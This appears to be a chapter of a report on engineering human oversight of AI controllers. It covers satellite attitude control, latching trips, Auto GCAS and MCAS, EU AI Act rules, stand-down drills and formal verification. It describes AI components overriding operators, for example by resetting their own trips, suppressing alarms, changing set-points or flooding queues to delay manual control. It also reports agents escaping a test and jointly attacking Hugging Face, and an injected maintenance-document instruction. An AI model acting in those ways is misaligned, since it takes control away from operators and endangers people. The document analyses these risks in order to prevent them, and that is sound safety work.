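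The Safety Cage did not intervene in any of the experiments. This is good evidence about the network, but it also means the experiments never tested the shutdown in orbit.

The team ran the same series of turns with the network and with the satellite's classical controller, which uses a fixed formula to compute torque from the pointing error and rotation rate. A turn counted as successful if the error on every axis stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

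| Series | Successful turns, network | Settling time, network | Successful turns, classical | Settling time of successful turns, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 | 44 to 96 s | 3 | 66 to 74 s |
| Six different turns | 6 | 52 to 124 s | 2 | 78 and 134 s |

The classical controller succeeded in every turn only when the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8° for the identical turns and 2° for the varied ones. These results do not show that neural networks control satellites better than classical methods. The 1° threshold was the network's training goal, whereas the satellite's original mission never needed accuracy finer than 17°. Nobody had tuned the classical controller for high precision, and Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference for the satellite's ordinary behaviour. The classical controller also gave smoother commands.

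The pointing errors were measured with the gyroscope alone, because InnoCube has no star camera to check them against. They therefore show how close each controller came to its target orientation according to the gyroscope, and would not include any error caused by gyroscope drift.

The simulations underestimated how long the turns would take. In the seven-turn series, the simulated network settled in 14 to 38 seconds, and the seven turns together took about half as long as they did in orbit. The network still reached its targets, but the difference is a reason to keep the Safety Cage, since a simulation that is wrong about settling times may also be wrong about how fast the satellite rotates.

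### Trips that stay tripped

On the heated vessel, the trip cuts the heat at 8 bar. Suppose the pressure then falls by 0.25 bar a minute, and the trip automatically turns the heat back on at 7.5 bar. An AI component with a target still set at 9 bar would bring the vessel back to 8 bar within a minute. The trip would act every three minutes, or 20 times an hour, so it would be routinely controlling the pressure, with no other protection if it failed. If each demand had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the trip could be expected to fail about once every 50 hours.

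A latching trip prevents this by staying tripped until a person resets it. One design uses a relay, a switch that closes when current flows through its coil. The pressure switch, the coil and one of the relay's contacts form a series circuit. While the relay is closed, that contact keeps the coil powered. At 8 bar the pressure switch opens, the coil loses its current and the contact opens. When the pressure falls, the pressure switch closes again, but the open contact still blocks the current. A reset button bridges that contact, and it works only if the pressure is back below the limit.

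Resetting the trip should only permit heating, and a separate command should start it. Otherwise the heater could come on at full power the moment someone presses the reset button. Putting that button beside the vessel also helps, because whoever presses it can see whether a fitter has opened a pipe.

Operators diagnose the fault before resetting the trip because different faults can cause the same trip. The pressure may have reached 8 bar because of a wrong set-point, a jammed power regulator or a liquid that has begun to react by itself. Lowering the set-point would not fix a jammed regulator, and restarting the heat during a runaway reaction could be disastrous.

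Engineers need records to diagnose the fault. NASA asks for engineering data from before, during and after a fault response, and says the response must not overwrite diagnostic data. For an AI component, the records should include its inputs, its proposed commands and the model version. If a restart erases them, engineers may never find out why the component proposed 9 bar.

Under the same guide, only people may return the spacecraft to service. Ground control diagnoses the failure and, if necessary, restores normal operation. If a fault response has ended a non-critical command sequence, the spacecraft must not resume it by itself. On New Horizons, a review board oversaw the recovery. On InnoCube, an operator has to reset and reconfigure the system after the Safety Cage acts.

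An AI component should not reset a trip that it caused, because whatever led it to the wrong command is probably still there. If it has calculated that 9 bar is best for this liquid, it will treat the trip as an obstacle that a reset can remove. Even an accurately reported self-test may not help, because it may depend on the same faulty sensor or model. Being able to reset the trip would also let the component exceed the limit again after a short delay.

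A monitor can still automatically return control from a backup controller to the AI component under a strict condition, because the backup has kept the system within its limits and the monitor can take over again. By contrast, the vessel's trip acts only after the ordinary controls have failed, and there may be no further protection behind it.

An AI component can still help with the diagnosis. It could compare the pressure curve with earlier trips and suggest that the regulator has jammed, as long as a person checks the regulator before pressing the button.

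### Recovery far from Earth

The case for letting a system recover by itself is strongest where signals take hours to arrive. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), which announced InnoCube's first flight under AI control, argues that the approach could become vital for the survival of spacecraft in deep space, where distance or delay rules out human intervention. If exchanging signals with Earth takes nine hours, a probe with six hours of battery power left will lose power before it receives instructions.

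Long delays justify on-board recovery, and space agencies accept this. NASA's handbook requires spacecraft to restore by themselves whatever functions they need to complete a critical event. The recovery it describes uses restarts and spare units that engineers can test before launch, and it does not depend on a learned component. New Horizons, for example, could restart its computer and rejoin its timeline in seven minutes without any AI component. Long delays therefore do not by themselves justify giving an AI component the authority to reset its own trip.

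A simple program outside the AI component can hold that authority instead. It might allow one restart after a shutdown and, if the component shuts down again, leave it off until operators on Earth respond. Suppose a probe has ten shutdowns a year and loses two days to each while people diagnose it. If eight have temporary causes, such as a radiation hit on the computer's memory, and one restart clears them, the probe loses 4 days a year instead of 20. In the other two cases, the probe goes through the same fault twice. The repeated fault may be harmless if the component points a camera, but not if it fires thrusters beside a space station.

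The restart should also remove as much of the old state as possible. NASA's handbook recommends that after each failed restart, the next one rely on less saved information, until the software reaches a fully known and tested configuration. For an AI component that learns in operation, this could mean going back to the last version engineers approved.

Some faults will not be covered by any prepared response. An AI component might find a recovery that no engineer wrote down, and whether to let it try depends on what would happen if the probe waited for instructions. If the probe will lose power before Earth can answer, even a 30 percent chance of recovery is better than none. If it can survive in safe mode for two weeks, waiting only delays the recovery, and an attempt that succeeds 95 percent of the time but destroys the probe in the other 5 percent would not be worth the risk. NASA's guide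 applies much the same test to fault protection in general. Under the guide, a response belongs on board only if ground control cannot practically provide one, or if the craft needs it within two weeks.

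## Who may override whom: operators, AI components and safety systems

Overriding a decision means replacing, blocking, reversing or suppressing it when the party that made it has authority over the system. For example, an AI component that resets its own trip overrides the safety system's decision. An AI component can override decisions in four ways. None requires malice, and each needs a different technical barrier.

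| Kind of override | Example on the heated vessel | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a contrary command | The operator turns the heat off and the component turns it back on | A manual switch that disconnects the component's commands until a person switches it back |
| Suppressing an alarm or trip | The component silences a 7.5-bar alarm as a nuisance | An alarm wired from its own sensor to the panel, and no write access to the safety system |
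| Changing the set-point or logic behind a decision | The component raises the limit shown on the screen, and the operator keeps heating because the pressure looks acceptable | Settings that change only when someone turns a key at the controller, and regular comparison with an approved copy |
| Preventing a person from taking control | The controller stays in automatic mode although the operator has selected manual | A stop button and a manual heater control that don't pass through the component's computer |

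Operators notice a contrary command fairly easily, because the heater they turned off comes back on. A changed limit is harder to detect because the screen looks normal, so the operator makes a reasonable decision from a wrong number. Losing the ability to take control is the most serious, because operators would need it to respond to any of the others.

An AI component can also delay an operator's override by sending the controller more requests than it can handle. Suppose the controller handles ten requests a second, in order of arrival, and the AI component sends twelve. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and an operator who selects manual mode has to wait two minutes for it. Giving the operator's requests their own queue would help, but a switch with its own cable is better because it doesn't depend on the controller keeping up.

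### In the loop, on the loop and in command

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human in command decides whether to use the system, for which tasks and within which limits, and can withdraw it. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined the same three terms slightly differently in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), and noted that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

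Google's data-centre staff were in the loop when they carried out the AI's cooling recommendations by hand. In the later version, they were on the loop and also in command, because they set the AI's limits and could turn it off. The engineers who reviewed Perseverance's plans before transmission were in the loop for each drive but not for each wheel movement.

The right form depends mostly on how many decisions there are. A system that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, would need 288 approvals a day. InnoCube's neural network, which sent commands once a second, would need 86,400. Nobody can give that many commands real attention, so a person who has to approve them will approve them by habit.

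### The order of priority

On the vessel, the safety system ranks first, the operator second and the AI component third. Engineers can build this order without any program that compares ranks, by putting three switches in series in the heater's supply:

heat on = trip closed AND operator permits AND AI component requests

The operator, the AI component and the safety system can each stop the heating, but none can start it alone. The operator cannot undo a trip at 8 bar by asking for more heat, and the AI component cannot undo the operator's "off".

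This works because "off" is the safe direction for a heater. For a pump that cools a reacting liquid, the safe direction is "on", so engineers would connect the switches in parallel to let any of the three start it. An aircraft, or a spacecraft near a station, may have no single safe direction, so its designers have to decide in advance whose command takes priority.

The strongest reason to rank the safety system above the operator is that operators sometimes misjudge the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a nuclear reactor lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators throttled them within minutes because they believed, from an instrument reading, that there was too much water and, from a lamp, that the valve had closed. The lamp showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Part of the core melted.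 The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on early in the accident.

An operator can also be wrong without breaking any safety limit. Suppose the AI component classifies ten of the operator's heating shutdowns a year as unnecessary, nine of them correctly. Each unnecessary shutdown spoils a batch worth €20,000. The tenth shutdown is necessary because a fitter has opened a pipe. If the component could turn the heat back on, it would save €180,000 a year but scald the fitter. It should therefore leave the heat off and display its assessment, which gives the operator a reason to check.

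Ranking the operator above the AI component is hardest to defend when the operator is wrong, the component is right, and no safety function covers the danger. Suppose the operator closes a cooling valve by mistake while the liquid is reacting, and the component predicts that the pressure will pass 10 bar even with the heater off. If engineers foresaw this case, the safety system can open the valve. Otherwise, the component can open it if engineers have allowed it to open the valve but never to close it. The operator may still deliberately close the valve again, so a mistaken operator could cause an accident that the component would have prevented.

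### The argument for final human authority

Those who would accept that risk usually assume that people carry the responsibility, can recognise the AI component's errors, and can act in time.

People carry the responsibility, but holding someone responsible doesn't give them effective control. The operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. The engineers who set a trip at 8 bar and the managers who approve it are also responsible. They exercise human authority in advance, and the trip carries out their decision. Human responsibility therefore supports having a human in command more clearly than having one in the loop.

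Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens the claim that people can recognise errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without an aid. Many also followed wrong advice from the aid even though their other instruments correctly showed the opposite.

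A follow-up by the same group with Rosenblatt in 2000 tested two remedies. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but not the number who missed events the aid hadn't announced. Pairs of people did no better than individuals. A plant that adds a second reviewer may therefore gain very little, because both reviewers can fail for the same reason.

Automation bias also reduces the benefit of a better AI component. If a component makes one bad proposal in 1,000 and the operator catches 90 percent of them, one bad proposal in 10,000 gets through. If a new version makes only one bad proposal in 10,000, but the operator now sees mistakes so rarely that he catches only half, one in 20,000 gets through. The component's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the rate of bad proposals that get through has only halved. Airport security scanners insert images of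 fake weapons so that staff see enough threats to stay alert. A command gate could do the same with simulated bad proposals that it never releases to the equipment.

The last premise, that people can act in time, depends on the process. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when asked to do so when there was no emergency. In 26 seconds, full heating would raise the pressure in the heated vessel by about 0.2 bar, which is harmless at 6 bar. A spacecraft approaching a station at 0.5 m/s would cover 13 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance. For operations on Mars, people can use their authority only before they transmit a plan. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may also unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST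 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The argument is therefore sound for decisions where a person has time to think and has evidence they can check independently of the AI component. It doesn't justify making an automatic protection wait for approval when an accident is seconds away.

### Auto GCAS

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot to prevent an undamaged aircraft from flying into the ground. By US Air Force figures, such crashes caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision from precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

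Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover at 12,500 feet, 11,000 feet and 9,000 feet. At the aircraft's average rate of descent, those three calls took about four seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

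No form of human approval would have saved him, because the person with authority was unconscious and the person who recognised the danger had no access to the controls.

Auto GCAS has to act late because earlier action would interfere with ordinary flying. A rule to pull up below 3,000 feet, for example, would make low-level training impossible. The system needs a limit based on the height required to level out, similar to the spacecraft's stopping distance. An aircraft that dives at 45° at 250 m/s and pulls 5 g needs roughly 450 metres. At 300 m/s it needs about 650, because the height grows with the square of the speed. Each second spent rolling upright adds 180 to 210 metres.

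The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. The system therefore must not perform a manoeuvre that could break up the aircraft or one that would interrupt a pilot who still has room to pull up. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, writes that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. The designers accepted that some crashes would still happen so that pilots would have little reason to switch the system off.

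The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick, so a person keeps final authority, but the recovery goes ahead unless the pilot acts. The weakness is that a conscious but disoriented pilot may believe the aircraft is climbing and cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved him. Removing the switch would solve that problem, but an error in the terrain map or the navigation could then cause the system to take control from a pilot who saw the ground clearly.

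Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same figures as minimums. An older count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. These figures come from organisations that helped develop the system, and they don't show how often it intervened unnecessarily. In the 2016 case, though, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it. Other air forces are also adopting the system. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028.

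Auto GCAS is a serious objection to the rule that a person must approve every important action, but a much weaker one to ranking an AI component below the operator. Hobbs and colleagues present it as a run-time assurance system in which the human pilot is the unverified controller, so it takes the safety system's place in the order of priority. It has one narrow task and doesn't plan the flight.

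### MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that moved the controls without a command from the pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the airflow became too steep. It measured that angle with only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it with the trim switches on his control wheel. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS acted again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 after another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS.

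The pilots could stop MCAS permanently with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the previous flight on the same Lion Air aircraft had used them and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of Flight 610 had to identify the problem amid several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel against the force of the air. MCAS acted once more after the power came back on.

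Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A human override should not count as protection if it requires a response within four seconds and a test pilot took more than ten.

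| | Auto GCAS | MCAS at the time of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for acting | Navigation, aircraft performance and a terrain map | One sensor |
| Warning | Alerts the pilot before acting | No warning specific to MCAS |
| If the pilot objects | The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre | Acted again five seconds after the pilot's correction ended |

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5° or more. MCAS now acts once for each high reading instead of repeatedly, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

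Neither system uses machine learning, so their records are no evidence of how reliable a neural network would be in the same role. But the way they divide authority between person and machine is still relevant to AI. An AI component that reapplied its command five seconds after every correction would exhaust an operator in the same way. When an operator switches to manual control, the system therefore has to stay in manual until a person switches it back. A component that may act against a person's command also needs more than one source of evidence and a limit on how much control it can exert.

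It is harder to ensure that a learned component meets the "do not impede" requirement. Engineers can work out from Auto GCAS's rules when it will act, then test those cases in flight. They can't list the situations in which a neural network would intervene, so it is safer to use a fixed monitor to trigger the takeover, even if a network proposes the escape route.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

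EU law will require some of these arrangements. Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

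Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can satisfy it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who can press the stop button but would be fired for halting production doesn't have that authority in practice.

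Trained people still missed events that the computer didn't report, so besides being aware of automation bias, an operator of the vessel needs a pressure alarm that doesn't depend on the AI component.

In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI systems used as safety components in managing digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI component that directly controls the pressure in a district heating network could be high-risk even if the plant doesn't call it a safety system, while one that only forecasts heating demand normally would not be.

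The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the start of the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an operator of such a system has no duty under Article 14, although the reasons for having a working stop control already apply.

### Stop controls and stand-down drills

Engineers have to decide what the stop button does. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power immediately, which suits a heated vessel. The other uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it, which suits a fast robot arm that needs its motors to brake. Stopping an AI component that regulates a turbine usually means handing control to the ordinary controller.

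A language-model agent is harder to stop because it can act through several tools and accounts at once. Ending the model's process may leave a scheduled command still set to run elsewhere, or another agent working on the same task. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's workshop said that isolating one computer may not be enough when an agent can reach many connected services. They discussed containing an agent by revoking its permissions.

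A stand-down drill tests whether this works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece, describes it as a check that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. It recommends giving agents no access until they pass. On the vessel, a drill could go like this:

1. The agent and any helper agents run on a test copy of the controller, with a task that takes an hour.
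2. Halfway through, an operator presses stop without telling the agents beforehand.
3. Staff try every password and token the agents held, and each one must fail.
4. They look in the controller's own log for commands that arrived after the stop, including scheduled ones.
5. They check that the ordinary controller has kept the pressure between 5 and 7 bar.

The agent's message that it has stopped doesn't count as a result. The controller's log does, because the agent can't write to it.

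Whether the vessel passes can depend on how soon the controller stops accepting a cancelled token. Suppose the agent sends a set-point every ten seconds and its token is valid for an hour. If the controller checks only the expiry time, the agent can send up to 360 more set-points after the operator cancels the token. If the controller checks each command against a current list of valid tokens, it rejects the next one.

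Homeland Security News Wire argues that agents should take part in the drill as a team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is limited evidence of how an agent in a plant would behave. It is still a good reason not to assume that ten agents that each stopped when alone will also stop when together.

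### The October 2026 practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, issued a set of ten voluntary practices under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. All four kinds of override can fit this definition if they are serious enough. A footnote gives the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as an example.

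"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance document to raise the vessel's set-point, and an agent reads and obeys it. The agencies would not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident, although the pressure rises just as it would if the agent had acted unprompted. The distinction is useful for investigators, who look for an attacker in one case and a fault in the agent in the other. Engineers who build the limits can ignore it, because a controller that rejects set-points above 7 bar works in both cases.

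Under several of the practices, organisations should build mechanisms to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, run drills, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later steps, which include shutting down affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and revoking the credentials they accessed. Before a restart, staff should verify that the shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or is tampered with.

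The practices are mainly for organisations, such as AI laboratories, that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". A plant that lets a language-model agent write set-points could adopt them, but InnoCube's small neural network isn't the kind of system they describe. Compliance is voluntary everywhere, although lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

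Many of the known incidents have occurred during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. They found no resulting harm.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices' focus on laboratories. He points out that the practice on monitoring lists the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services, but the criticism is fair for a plant, where the log of which account changed a set-point may be the best evidence available. The omission is limited to monitoring, since the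 practices do call for revoking credentials after an incident.

A plant would also have to adapt the advice on shutdown. Stopping a training run wastes computing time but endangers no one. If copies of the same AI component regulate ten turbines and one copy misbehaves, pausing "similar agents" means withdrawing all ten copies at once. That is safe only if each turbine switches to its ordinary controller and keeps running.

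Two other documents are aimed more at plant operators. NSA and its partners released joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025, and CISA (2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with agencies from four other countries the following May. The second document covers agents in critical infrastructure and defence. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, under human oversight and with explicit accountability. For the vessel, that could mean letting the agent recommend set-points for some months, then letting it write them within a narrow range, and widening the range only after it has passed its stand-down drills.

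## How the limits are verified

When an agent passes a stand-down drill, staff learn only that it stopped on that day, under those conditions. To rely on a limit, engineers need evidence for four claims: the limit is the right one, the mechanism enforces it, nothing can bypass the mechanism, and its assumptions hold in operation. Evidence for one claim rarely supports another. For example, engineers could prove that the trip opens its switch at 8 bar, but if corrosion had weakened the heated vessel's walls so that they failed at 7 bar, the vessel would fail before the trip acted.

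| Claim | On the heated vessel | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is the right one | Tripping at 8 bar leaves enough room below the 10 bar that the walls withstand | Hazard analysis such as STPA, calculation, physical tests |
| The mechanism enforces it | The heat goes off whenever the pressure reaches 8 bar | Model checking, theorem proving, reachability analysis, fault injection |
| Nothing bypasses it | The AI component has no other path to the heater and no write access to the trip | Inspection of cables, networks and passwords, and attempts to get through |
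| Its assumptions hold in operation | The sensor reads correctly and the liquid produces no heat of its own | Periodic tests, run-time checks, operating records |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property. It mostly supports the claim about enforcement, and its main forms are model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis.

### Model checking and the Remote Agent

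A model checker takes a finite-state model and a property, often written in temporal logic, and explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails anywhere, the checker outputs the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. If it finds no failure, the property holds for the model. It holds for the real program only if the model left out nothing important.

The method is most useful for software that runs several tasks at once. Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders, far too many to test. But most of those orders pass through the same states. Each task can be at only 21 points, which makes 441 combinations. The checker examines each combination once for each set of values the program's variables can take.

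NASA used model checking on the Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. The Remote Agent was an older kind of AI that planned activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults using hand-written rules and models, with no learned component.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked part of it in 1997, while it was still in development. They turned about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model for a model checker called SPIN. The code managed locks, which stop one task from turning a camera off while another needs it on. One property was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The other was that if a locked setting fails on board, every task that relies on it eventually stops:

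G (setting broken → F tasks stopped)

F without a time limit means "at some later moment". The check found five errors. Four arose because tasks interleaved in unexpected ways, and the fifth only wasted time. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Each search took at most 20 seconds, but building the model took 12 person-weeks.

One of the errors was in a task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. Before going to sleep, it compared a counter of events with the last value it had read. If an event arrived between this comparison and the task going to sleep, the task missed the event and stayed asleep. The remedy is a critical section, which is code that no other task can interrupt.

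The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, it failed to turn off the ion engine as planned. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same pattern, a comparison followed by sleep with no critical section around them. The 1997 check had missed this instance because programmers wrote that code later, in another part of the software. The probe was never in danger, and a single command could have disabled the Remote Agent completely.

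The NASA group that had done the 1997 check then tried to find the error over a weekend, without being told what it was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines by eye and modelled the most suspicious part, and the model checker found the deadlock. This is good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the whole program, because some of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997.

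### Theorem proving and reachability analysis

A theorem prover takes definitions, assumptions and a claim. A person usually guides the proof, and the program checks that every step follows. Unlike a basic model checker, it can cover infinitely many states, such as every possible distance and speed.

Slagel and colleagues used one to prove a general rule for monitors that hand control to a backup, with the AI component left as a black box. To apply the rule, engineers have to prove three statements about their own design:

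1. At the start, the system is within its limits, and either the monitor's condition for letting the AI component continue holds or the backup can take over safely.
2. Whatever the AI component does between two checks, the system stays within its limits, and if the monitor's condition no longer holds, the backup can still take over safely.
3. From every state in which it may take over, the backup keeps the system within its limits for as long as it runs.

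If the backup can return control, the proofs must also show that the monitor's condition holds whenever the backup does so. The proofs still need physical bounds on the black box. For drones, they assume a maximum speed, because no monitor could protect against a drone that might cover any distance between two checks.

Trying to prove a design can expose a requirement that its engineers never wrote down. In an example with one drone following another, Slagel and colleagues found that their proof needed the time between checks to be no more than:

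(Vmax − Vmin)/A

Vmax and Vmin are the highest and lowest speeds, and A is the braking strength. For speeds of 5 to 10 m/s and braking of 2.5 m/s², the monitor has to check at least every two seconds.

In the same example, with one check a second, the formula printed in the paper has the backup take over when the gap is 3.75 metres above the minimum separation. But a follower at 10 m/s behind a leader at 5 m/s closes 5 metres before the next check and another 5 while braking, so it needs 10. The formula probably lost a term when it was copied from the prover into the paper. An engineer who used the printed version would build an unsafe monitor, which is a reason to test even a proven design.

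Reachability analysis takes a time window, a range of starting states, the controller and the equations that describe the equipment. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in that time. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for those starting states and that window.

Suppose the spacecraft approaching the station starts between 19.5 and 20.5 metres away, at 0.48 to 0.52 m/s. It coasts for 10 seconds and then brakes at full strength. After coasting, it is between 14.3 and 15.7 metres away. At 0.52 m/s it needs 13.5 metres to stop, so it stops at least 0.8 metres short of the station. For complicated systems, the computed region is larger than the true one. If it extended a metre too far towards the station here, it would overlap the station, and the tool could not confirm that the approach is safe even though every real path is safe.

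### The monitor and the neural network

Engineers can apply the same methods to the neural network itself. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for reachability analysis of systems that a network controls. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 test problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons runs a car's cruise control. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance, which is about 52 metres at the starting speed.

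Such a proof would cover five seconds, starting speeds within 0.2 m/s of each other and one exact model of the cars. One of the tools, immrax, can analyse only a controller that acts continuously, so it solves a slightly different problem from the one in which a network acts ten times a second.

The difficulty comes from neurons that switch on and off. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs x when x is positive and otherwise 0, and another does the same for −x. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper limits gives a bound of 2 on their sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never on together. A tool can find this maximum by checking positive and negative x separately. But each neuron can double the number of cases, and 100 of them, as in the cruise control, could produce about 10³⁰. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them,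 but no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between tools that try to prove properties of neural networks without modelling the equipment the networks control. Thirteen tools took part, and α,β-CROWN won. Each set of problems had a six-hour time limit, which for a set of 100 is an average of 3.6 minutes per problem. The organisers still call neural-network verification an open problem, despite years of progress.

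The size of a network is an incomplete measure of what the tools can do. The competition included VGGNet-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but verifying a classifier typically means checking whether small changes to a single image alter its answer. A proof that they don't is useful, but it doesn't cover other images, and the answer could still be wrong.

The tools can be wrong. In the competition, an incorrect answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn. Many of the methods also prove results for exact numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on rounding in 2026, but acknowledge that the verdict in extremely close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. A proof meant for a flight computer therefore needs a margin for rounding.

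The monitor is far easier to verify. The spacecraft's monitor evaluates only one formula, with distance, speed and a few margins. A proof about the monitor doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whether the network has a hundred neurons or a billion. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that, for large models in general, formal proof should concentrate on components and interfaces whose correct behaviour engineers can specify.

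Verifying the network is still useful. A monitor for pedestrians may need its own network to recognise them, so verifying the monitor would also involve the hard problem of verifying a network. A proof about the network can also reduce interventions, because a network that provably brakes in time will rarely trigger the backup.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a mechanism fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If it has just done so, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a good result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

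e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ ≈ 3/n

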